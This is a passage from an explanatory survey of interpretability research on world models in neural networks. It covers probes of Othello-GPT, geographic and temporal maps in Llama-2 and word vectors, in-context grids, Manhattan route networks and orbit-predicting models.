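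(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.06 / 0.20 = −0.30.

The probe was less accurate than a method that ignores flips. Its accuracy is well above chance, but that is not evidence that the network tracks flips.

| Labels | Probe | Floor | Accuracy | Headroom score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

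With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, a linear probe reached 0.99. Garg reports that it recovered 92% of the headroom, though the rounded numbers in the table would give about 95%. The case for an internal board that includes flips is therefore strong, but it depends on the relative labels.

The result depends on the choice of floor. A cruder floor, which uses only the move number and the square's position, scores 0.62 and makes every probe look better. A floor that approximated flips with rough rules would score above 0.80, so less of each probe's score could be attributed to the network.

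### The bag of heuristics

The network itself may also use rough rules. In the LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) traced how individual neurons contribute to the network's representation of the board. One neuron roughly follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, because a move at A4 may well have flipped the discs next to it. But the neuron also responds when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

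The rule covers one stretch of one column, so the network needs other neurons for the same pattern elsewhere. Lin and colleagues also found neurons that recognise the patterns making a particular move legal. For about 75% of the 1,036 such patterns, at least one neuron among those in three of the later layers detected the pattern almost perfectly. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned many independent local rules, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

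If they are right, the network may have no general grasp of what it means to trap a line of discs. It would have learned the rule separately for each part of the board, whereas a person who learns it in one corner can apply it everywhere. The edits that produced unreachable boards do not refute this, because an impossible position can consist entirely of familiar local patterns. Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still changed its predictions in this phase, so the network seems to use the board as well as any shortcuts.

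Later research confirmed part of the objection. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions, to predict each neuron's activation from the board. In one late layer, short trees explained more than 70% of the variation in each of 913 of the layer's 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with the trees' output, but did much worse when they removed the neurons.

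A more selective test disabled only the neurons for one pattern that makes a given square legal. Outside the central area, the probability of moving there fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the square legal, compared with 0.8% where a different pattern did. The rules therefore contribute to the network's predictions, but the move usually kept at least 1% of its original probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute, citing research on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not fit such rules.

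The rules in these late layers also refer to the board. A typical rule might require that one square is empty, the next is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine". A neuron can apply such a rule only if earlier layers have already computed the state of those squares, so these heuristics depend on the internal board and are not an alternative to it.

### Several games in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on mixtures of games. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two discs of a trapped line. In another, it deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them. A third keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles which token names which square.

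The network used much of the same board representation across games rather than learning a separate one for each. Directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in a game with different rules nearly as well as directions from that game's own probe. The directions for ordinary Othello and the scrambled game had a similarity of only about 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. After a rotation the similarity was 0.98, whereas rotation brought random directions only to 0.68. The board representation therefore does not depend on particular tokens or on one set of flipping rules.

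Some sequences of moves are legal under two sets of rules but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the network's choice between the rules of ordinary Othello and those of the variant with fewer flips to a small circuit in the middle layers. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Steering the circuit raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%. A network that had learned only a collection of unrelated rules would be unlikely to have such a switch. However, the experiment provides little evidence about how the network computes each flip, which it could still do piecemeal.

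The network also in effect tracked only the likelier game's board, rather than keeping every possible board up to date. Sequences that stay legal in both ordinary Othello and the deletion game soon become extremely rare in the deletion game. On these sequences, a probe for the deletion game's board was only about 67% accurate, compared with 99% for the ordinary board.

### What the illegal moves reveal

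Othello-GPT sometimes makes illegal moves, which a short program containing the rules of Othello would never do. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had the version trained on random games play both sides of 1,000 games, picking each move at random according to the network's probabilities. Every move was legal in 885 of the games. Since a game has nearly 60 moves, a game's first illegal move occurred about once per 500 moves played.

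Lin and colleagues suggested that errors could come from rare positions that the local rules handle badly. The self-played games fit that explanation but do not establish it. The network gives every square at least a small probability, so choosing moves according to those probabilities will occasionally produce an illegal move even if the network ranks all the legal ones first.

Cao and colleagues also inserted three kinds of illegal move into games: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap no discs, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. They then trained linear probes on the resulting activations. One probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, and another, which also had to identify the type of violation, was right 78% of the time. The activations therefore carry information about the rules as well as the board, though probes recover it less accurately.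 Nobody has yet edited this information to see whether the network uses it.

### A correct board from a patchwork of rules

The network can represent the board correctly even if it computes that representation with a patchwork of rules. The probes and edits test what the activations represent and how the network uses them, while the bag of heuristics describes how the network computes them. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of a circuit that adds numbers in parallel. Each part performs a simple logical operation that doesn't look like addition, but the whole circuit adds correctly.

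The network's design may even favour a patchwork of local checks. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. Another reader points out that Othello-GPT cannot do this, because it finishes computing the board for one move only in its late layers, and the early layers that process the next move cannot use that result. Working through the moves in order could take up to 60 steps, and the network has eight layers. Running many local checks in parallel, with later layers correcting earlier ones, may be close to the best it can do.

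The model's representation of the board is also more orderly than the rules that produce it. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) point out that an ordinary set of linear probes treats every combination of square and colour separately, even though squares and colours are distinct concepts. Their probe combines one vector for the square with another for its contents. When Cao and colleagues compared the two methods, the combined probe was 99.2% accurate and the ordinary one 99.4%, although the combined probe had only 58% as many parameters.

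Still, a patchwork counts as less understanding on Freeborn's account, which holds that a system understands more when it captures the structure of its subject compactly. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, Othello-GPT has good state-of-the-world understanding because it tracks the discs as they change. The evidence that it has principled understanding of flipping is much weaker.

### From a closed game to ordinary language

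Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics. It has a world model in the minimal sense, because its activations represent the state of the board and changing them changes its predictions in the way the rules require. It also shows that strings of symbols can contain enough information for a learner to reconstruct the process that generated them. Bender and Koller could reply that the network has recovered a structure of 64 squares with three possible states each, and that nothing connects this structure with actual discs.

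In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that large language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the experiments show the network acquired a representation that it uses to predict moves. If "world understanding" means having such a representation, the evidence confirms it, but only for Othello.

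Othello games differ from human writing in several ways that justify this restriction. A list of Othello moves determines the whole state of the game, while a news report leaves out almost everything about the situation it describes. The training games contain no false statements, and they all follow the same few rules. Because the moves are random, the games also cover an enormous variety of positions, whereas people write about what interests them and tend to say similar things.

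Training on selectively chosen moves, like those in championship games, might make a model track the board less accurately. The best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong on the version trained on championship games and 1.7% on the version trained on random games. The championship version also did worse on Vafa and colleagues' tests of coherence. But its training set was more than a hundred times smaller, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the selection of moves or the shortage of games caused the difference.

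Li and colleagues proposed looking for similar representations in models trained on natural language. This is easy in Othello because a short program can replay any game and label every square for the probe. No program can do the same for an ordinary paragraph, so researchers who study language models have to begin with facts they can look up independently, such as the locations of cities.

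## Maps and dates read out of models trained on text

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used the known locations of cities and other places to search for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They chose the versions without post-training, so anything they found came from next-token prediction.

### A world map from Llama-2

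They gave the models 39,585 place names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They trained a linear probe on the activations for some of the names to predict latitude and longitude, then tested it on the rest. The plotted predictions from the largest model looked like a blurred map of the world.

They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

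R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The probes scored 0.88 on the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 on the largest. On the largest model, they also scored 0.86 for places in the United States, 0.84 for the years historical figures died, and 0.36 for places in New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

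Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn more than a huge collection of superficial statistics, and that Llama-2 has "basic ingredients of a world model". They did not claim to have found a complete world model that could work out causes and effects.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the map came from the probe rather than the model. If the activations only marked which country a place is in, the probe could still learn each country's average coordinates and put every French town in the middle of France, so they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were nearer the true location than the prediction for the place itself, which would be 0.5 for random guesses. For the largest model, leaving the country out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to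 put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into degrees.

None of this shows that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, the researchers looked for single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's, and found some whose activity tracked places or dates. They fixed one "time neuron" in the smallest model at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a well-known song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing the value could change the decade the model predicted.

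The evidence for space is weaker. When Gurnee and Tegmark switched off one "space neuron", the predictions that worsened most included the word "Europe" in a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. Another neuron mattered most in descriptions of climate. The model evidently uses these neurons, but a model could name Etna's continent without having any coordinates for the volcano. Gurnee and Tegmark did not try the counterpart of flipping a disc in Othello, which would be to move a city on the internal map and see whether the model's answers about distances and directions changed to match.

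### The same probes on static word vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the probing with static word vectors instead of Llama-2's activations. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from which other words appear near it. For a name of several words, the paper averaged their vectors, without using a network to process the name. The probes still explained about half the variance, with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

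Averaging is crude, since it gives Paris in Texas the same vector as Paris in France. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. It computes each vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles it shares links with. The table compares the results on places that have such a vector. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude. "Order within countries" is the correlation between true and predicted positions after subtracting each country's average.

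| Source of the numbers | R² | Order within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on R², but their median error is twice as large. R² squares the errors, so a few places on the wrong continent lower it more than many that are slightly off. Both language models have much lower median errors than the article vectors. For year of death, the article vectors had an R² of 0.80 and Llama-2-7B 0.82, with median errors of 109 and 84 years.

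The article vectors also had two advantages over a language model. Someone had already determined which Paris was meant, while a language model must infer this from the name. The vectors also came from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz uses them to show that fixed word associations can support most of the probe's success, and does not present them as a fair competitor to Llama-2.

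For example, the names of places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while the names of places farther west have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. No single word here gives a longitude, but a probe can estimate one by adding up many such associations.

### Countries and continents

Barenholtz then tested how well a probe could predict a place's coordinates from its country alone. Guessing the average position of the other places in the correct country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2-7B. A probe could therefore score 0.9 on this task without any information about where places are within a country.

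Every set of vectors or activations ordered places within countries poorly, though Llama-2's did least badly. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for that place's country raised its R² from 0.88 to about 0.93. But the activations contain more local geography than this probe extracted, and one set of weights for the whole world seems to be a poor way to read it. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership could predict, a new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53.

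The probes did much worse when whole continents were left out of their training data than when countries were. Every probe did worse than guessing the average, with R² between −0.94 and −0.03. With the Americas missing, the median error in longitude for Llama-2 was 152 degrees out of a possible 180. A missing country usually has neighbours in the training data, but hardly any places outside the Americas lie as far west.

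If Llama-2 stored latitude and longitude along two straight axes, a probe trained on the other continents should have been able to place cities and landmarks on the missing one, so its failure is evidence against that arrangement. It is weaker evidence against the arrangement Gurnee and Tegmark had guessed, in which the model locates places relative to a mesh of nearby reference points, because a probe could not learn to convert reference points for a continent left out of its training. The probes did slightly better on dates. With whole periods left out, Llama-2-7B still had an R² of 0.19 for year of death, while all the static vectors fell below zero.

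Barenholtz claims that accurate probes, even on places they were not trained on, cannot distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations, not that language models lack such a model. The comparison does not cover interventions, and the largest model in it was Llama-2-7B.

### What the names give away

Some of the score does not even require word associations. Garg computed a floor for these datasets, meaning the score that simple features of the input are enough to reach. This floor used only spelling, in the form of the two- to four-character fragments in each name. A predictor could learn, for instance, that names containing "São" are often in Brazil.

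For places around the world, this floor is 0.61, slightly above what the averaged word vectors achieved. The published scores of 0.88 and 0.91 close 70% to 77% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. For places in the United States, the floor is 0.46 and the probes close 63% to 75% of the gap. Llama-2 therefore adds a good deal of information that is not in the names, although Barenholtz's results suggest that much of it is the kind that static vectors also hold.

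For New York City, the spelling floor is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The smallest Llama-2 model scored 0.22, below the floor, and the largest scored 0.36, within the interval. Gurnee and Tegmark took the improvement with size as a sign that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. But names in this dataset often contain a borough or a number, and larger models may just be better at using these clues.

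### Why word statistics contain a map

It may seem odd that counting words produces anything like geography. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain it mathematically. They start from how often two words appear near each other, compared with how often they would by chance:

score = log [P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word))].

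Their main assumption is that for certain groups of words, such as months, years or places, this score depends only on how far apart the things they name are in time or space. They prove that word vectors learned from such scores must then form a regular shape that reflects those distances.

Boston, New York and Washington can illustrate how this works. They lie almost on a line, with New York about halfway. Suppose that each neighbouring pair has a score of 0.5, meaning that writers mention the two cities together about 1.65 times as often as chance would predict. Boston and Washington, being farther apart, score 0.25, and each city scores 1 with itself. These word-vector models assign each city a list of numbers so that multiplying two cities' lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the score for that pair.

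If we subtract the average of the three lists from each one, the direction in which they differ most puts Boston at 0.61, New York at 0 and Washington at −0.61. The cities are in the right order and evenly spaced, although the only input was how often people mention them together. A probe only has to stretch and shift this scale to turn it into degrees. In a second, weaker direction, New York is at −0.53 and the other two cities are at 0.26, so the line of cities is bent. Karkada and colleagues also predict such bends. More cities produce more of these directions, which a probe can combine to locate each city more precisely.

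In models trained on real text, the months form a circle and the years a curve, much as the theory predicts. This holds for both simple word vectors and the activations of large language models. The word vectors for the months kept their shape even when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together. Their explanation is that the season affects the use of many other words, and a month's connections with those words are enough to place it in the year. Borders and languages presumably matter as well as distance for placing cities, which would fit Barenholtz's finding that country membership accounts for most of the score.

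In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) found similar structure without fitting a probe. Their method subtracts the vectors of a few late texts from those of a few early ones, then ranks other texts along the resulting line. The ranking recovered much of the true chronological order, and a similar method worked for places. Because these methods use only a few labelled examples, they leave much less opportunity than a probe does for the geography to come from the researchers instead of the model.

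### Is it a map if it comes from word statistics?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, had little doubt about Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their conclusion, arguing that a correlation with location is not a causal, semantic model of the world. Barenholtz's findings strengthen this objection. Someone with a map of France can see that Lyon is south of Dijon, and someone with maps of two continents can work out how to join them. A large number of associations between places and vocabulary is enough to identify the right country but works poorly for these two tasks.

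The opposite answer is that whether something is a map doesn't depend on how it was made. Cartographers once drew coastlines from sailors' reports, and no one thinks their maps were merely summaries of what the sailors said. In the three-city example, the scores follow distance because distance affects how people live and what they write, and the vectors preserve that structure. On this view, learning statistics and building a world model are compatible, because the statistics are the evidence from which a learner builds the model.

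I find the second answer convincing about origins, but it leaves out use.

Millière and Buckner's standard also requires a representation to guide what the system does next. A probe can find latitudes in a file of static vectors, but the file does nothing with them. A language model might use the latitudes it encodes. To test whether it does, researchers need places whose positions the model cannot already associate with their names.

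### Maps formed while reading a prompt

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, made up such places. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated everyday words in a square grid and moved through it at random, one step at a time, writing down each word they landed on. They gave the model only this list. Because the arrangement was random, the model could not have learned from its training text which words were neighbours.

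As the list grew longer, the activations of four open models came to mirror the grid, confirming an earlier finding. Words from neighbouring squares had more similar activations than words from distant ones. The models could also continue the list with a word from an adjacent square when the list was at the start of their own reply. They did much worse when the same list was in the user's message, although their activations mirrored the grid at least as well.

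A harder test added examples of a rule after the list. An example might pair "city" with "wing", the word two squares below it, and the model then had to apply the same rule to a new word. The open models got at most about 40% right on the smaller grid. They did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, and some scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call the internal grids largely "inert", meaning a probe can read them but the model does not use them for the task.

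The researchers gave the same test to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering. These did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models solved the problem almost perfectly when given the coordinates, and could usually identify when a list came from a grid. The researchers could not inspect the models' activations, so it is unclear whether the models had an accurate grid and failed to use it or never formed one. Newer models may do better.

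A few months later, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that models made more use of these grids when they were first shown up to 32 solved problems of the same kind. Each problem had its own arrangement of words, so the model could not copy an answer. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families, and the examples helped even when their words formed a different shape from the question's.

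The solved examples moved the model's map to different directions in its activations but did not make the map better, since probes read the grid about equally well with and without the examples. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions that encoded the grid and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. The difference was larger when the prompt contained solved examples, which is causal evidence that the model relied on the grid more. The reliance was still partial, and the researchers note that some of the improvement may come from shortcuts such as eliminating unlikely answers.

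An "inert" map may therefore still be useful. A model can have the right structure in its activations but use it only after prompting, so a wrong answer does not show that the structure is missing.

### Rooms described in eight languages

Everyday descriptions of space are less regular than grids. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on text-only descriptions of 100 simulated homes in eight languages. The easiest questions were about facts concerning single objects. For harder ones, the model had to imagine the scene from another viewpoint, update it after a series of actions, or write out the whole arrangement as a graph.

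The models failed at changing viewpoint. Except for the smallest model, which struggled even with the easy questions, every model scored less than half as well on viewpoints as on simple facts in every language. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on simple facts and 23% on viewpoints. Some apparent successes were also unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B got 90% on one yes-or-no task about rotation in English but 0% to 3% in most other languages, which looks more like a tendency to give the same answer than an ability to rotate a scene.

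Failing the viewpoint questions does not show that a language model only remembers sentences about a room and has no model of the room itself. People have models of rooms, yet those who took the same text-only test in a small pilot by Pan and colleagues scored 0% on these questions in all eight languages. The researchers attribute these scores to the load on working memory, since a reader has to hold a whole room in mind with nothing to look at or draw on. Asking the language models to reason step by step raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's viewpoint score by 32 percentage points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16.

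## Predicting taxi routes and orbits with and without a correct model

The word grids showed that a model can answer wrongly even though its activations contain a good map. A program can also give nearly perfect answers without a map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified version of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of possible positions, because hardly any of them contain a full column.

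Researchers often test a model of a game by checking whether its top prediction is a legal move, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered all the rules if it identifies exactly the legal next moves after every sequence of moves. But a model that is nearly always right about the next move can still be far from recovering the rules. In a game where players drop discs into columns, a column with four free spaces and one with ten both allow the next disc, but only the second allows a fifth. Tests therefore need to cover sequences of moves long enough to reveal such differences.

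### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that do this for any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the compression test, a model should allow the same continuations after two histories that reach the same state, and in the distinction test, it should allow different continuations after histories that reach different states.

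For example, a taxi might start in the northwest corner of a three-by-three grid of intersections, where one-way streets run only east (E) and south (S). The routes ES and SE both end at the central intersection, so a model should allow the same continuations after either. If it allows another ES after one route but not the other, it fails the compression test for this pair.

The routes E and S end at different intersections, but both allow E or S as the next move, so a next-move test cannot distinguish them. However, the taxi can go south twice more after E and only once more after S. The shortest continuations that reveal this difference are SS, SES and ESS, which are all legal after E and illegal after S. The paper calls such a set the boundary between two states.

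To define the scores, let T(q) be all the continuations that are truly legal from state q, and M(s) all those that the model accepts after history s. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, which was 0.01 in the main experiments. For histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to states q₁ and q₂, let B be the true boundary and B′ the boundary implied by the model's own choices. Then

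recall = |B ∩ (M(s₁) − M(s₂))| / |B|

precision = |B′ ∩ (T(q₁) − T(q₂))| / |B′|.

The bars count continuations, ∩ means "in both sets", and the minus sign removes whatever is also in the second set. Suppose a model gets SES and ESS right but rejects SS after both routes. Its recall is 2/3. Suppose it also accepts EE after E, where the street has run out, and rejects EE after S, where it is legal. The model's boundary is then SES, ESS and EE. Only the first two are correct, so its precision is also 2/3.

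Compression uses the precision formula with q₁ = q₂. Two histories that lead to the same state have the same legal continuations, so the pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise. A model has to do well on both compression and distinction, because the random Connect-4 program would score perfectly on compression by accepting every continuation after every history, but its recall on distinction would be 0.

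### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks that learned to give directions in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example consisted of a start, a destination, and the turns between them, written as compass directions such as "N" or "SW". The researchers trained networks with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on each of three sets of routes. The first set contained the shortest paths between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides. The second contained shortest paths computed after randomly lengthening streets to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks, with the point where each walk ended as its destination.

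The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Given new pairs of starts and destinations, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. The table shows their results on harder tests. In the last two columns, a random legal turn replaced the network's output at 10% or 75% of steps.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
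|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

Detours on 1% of steps cut the first network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. After a detour, a driver with a street map would plan a new route from there.

The network trained on random walks did far better. It had the most data, with 91 million routes against 2.9 million shortest paths, but quantity is probably not the main reason. The network trained on routes with traffic was the same size, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and had 31 million routes, but it did no better than a much smaller network trained on shortest paths. Random walks include turns that a sensible driver would avoid, so the training data include routes that continue after a wrong turn. Othello-GPT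 shows the same pattern, with a compression score of 0.98 after training on random games and 0.00 after training on championship games.

Even the random-walk network failed the compression test for half of the states, though this figure depends on the threshold for accepting a move. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the network's compression score to 0.79, with a distinction recall of 0.97, while raising it to 0.1 lowered the compression score to 0.16. No threshold gave the other two networks good scores on both tests.

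The researchers also reconstructed a street map from each network's routes. They sampled 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and added a false street only where a route made no sense on the real map. The random-walk network's map included streets labelled northwest that headed east, and streets that would have had to pass over others. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers corrupted correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true street map.

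### Losing one's place on a correct map

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk network and found an accurate map. They averaged the activations at each intersection to get a direction representing it. For 99.6% of intersections, the most active direction correctly identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. A probe also predicted which intersection each legal move leads to, with 89% accuracy at intersections left out of its training.

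The network uses this map. In one experiment, the researchers edited the encoded position of a taxi that was one move from its destination, changing it to another intersection that was also one move away but in a different direction. The network then chose the correct move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when the researchers used the directions of random intersections. The network also encodes the direction of the destination. When this encoding was removed, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

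One reason the implied map looked so bad is that the routes used to draw it were much longer than those in training, with a median of 32 moves between start and destination, compared with 9. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the errors to the way the network stores positions. It represents about 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its activations. Late in a long trip, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the network can mistake it for another. If the network then continued with sensible moves from the wrong intersection, the map would need a nonexistent street to explain the route. This may be why random errors produced a better-looking map.

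Their results also show that a network can get a low compression score even when it correctly encodes where routes lead. They inspected 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair the network had correctly encoded that both routes led there. The errors came in later moves. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A pair has to pass on 30 sampled continuations, which had a median length of 85 moves at the longest distances, so one misjudged move among roughly 2,500 is enough to fail it.

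This explanation is good but may be incomplete. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with frequent detours rose only from 63% to 72%. Either the repair was imperfect or something else also goes wrong. The original tests were still right about behaviour, since a navigator that loses its place on a long trip is unreliable however good its map is, but they could not reveal the cause.

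The earlier conclusion about the other two networks still holds. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths and 17% in the one trained on routes with traffic. A probe that the original study trained directly on the activations found the right intersection over 90% of the time, so the result depends partly on the method of reading. But the streets were also hard to read, and editing the encoded position rarely had the intended effect. Both networks did have a working compass, so they seem to have learned which way to head without learning much of the street plan.

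More training and different objectives can improve such networks. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the random walks six times instead of once. With ordinary next-token prediction, it scored 0.65 on compression and produced valid routes 85% of the time with 75% detours. They also trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, which should reward it for keeping a compact, up-to-date record of its location. This raised the scores to 0.71 and 95%. Using the original study's code, Beckmann and colleagues found a smaller advantage in compression, 0.56 against 0.52. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens ahead improves compression on this benchmark, but Teoh and colleagues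 found no gain.

### Planets and the inductive bias probe

Manhattan's streets follow no simple law, so a network can only learn them one by one. Planets do follow one. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that they move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides, about which Kepler's ellipses are no help. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has got as far as Newton.

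They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so a fairer baseline is to predict that each planet stays at its last position. The network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's.

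To find out what the network had learned, the researchers studied how it generalised from a few examples of a new task. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to pick some over others. Someone who thinks in terms of Newton's law should pick rules that depend on masses, distances and velocities. The researchers created 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples whose answers depended only on such quantities. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task and recorded its answers for new orbits.

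When a domain has a finite number of states and the answers are yes or no, this inductive bias probe gives two scores that resemble compression and distinction:

respecting state = probability of the same answer, given the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − probability of the same answer, given different states.

For orbits, where states vary continuously, the researchers compared the network's copies with a simple learner given the true masses, distances and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

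In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on the distance from the sun. When they gave the true state to a very simple learner, which averages the two most similar examples, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

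The force task was harder than it may seem because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which a network cannot infer from a list of positions. A light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues included the true force at two moments of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. This time the force did weaken with distance, but the formula, F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, was still wrong.

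In Othello, the networks seem to have relied partly on the set of legal next moves instead of the true state. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to write out the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Positions that share legal moves are easy to confuse for a network previously trained only to predict moves. The network trained on random walks through Manhattan also encodes intersections with the same legal turns similarly, but its encodings still distinguish nearly all of them, so such grouping doesn't rule out a detailed map.

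### Tokens, memory and two correct models of an orbit

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit result partly on how the data was encoded. The original researchers had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network therefore had to learn from the orbits that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501, and it learned such relationships only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read coordinates from the trained network's token vectors, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clusters. A network can hardly learn the effect of distance when it represents positions this inaccurately.

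They measured the effect of the number of tokens on a simpler problem, a point that swings back and forth along a line. With V tokens and D training examples, the error in the learned map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

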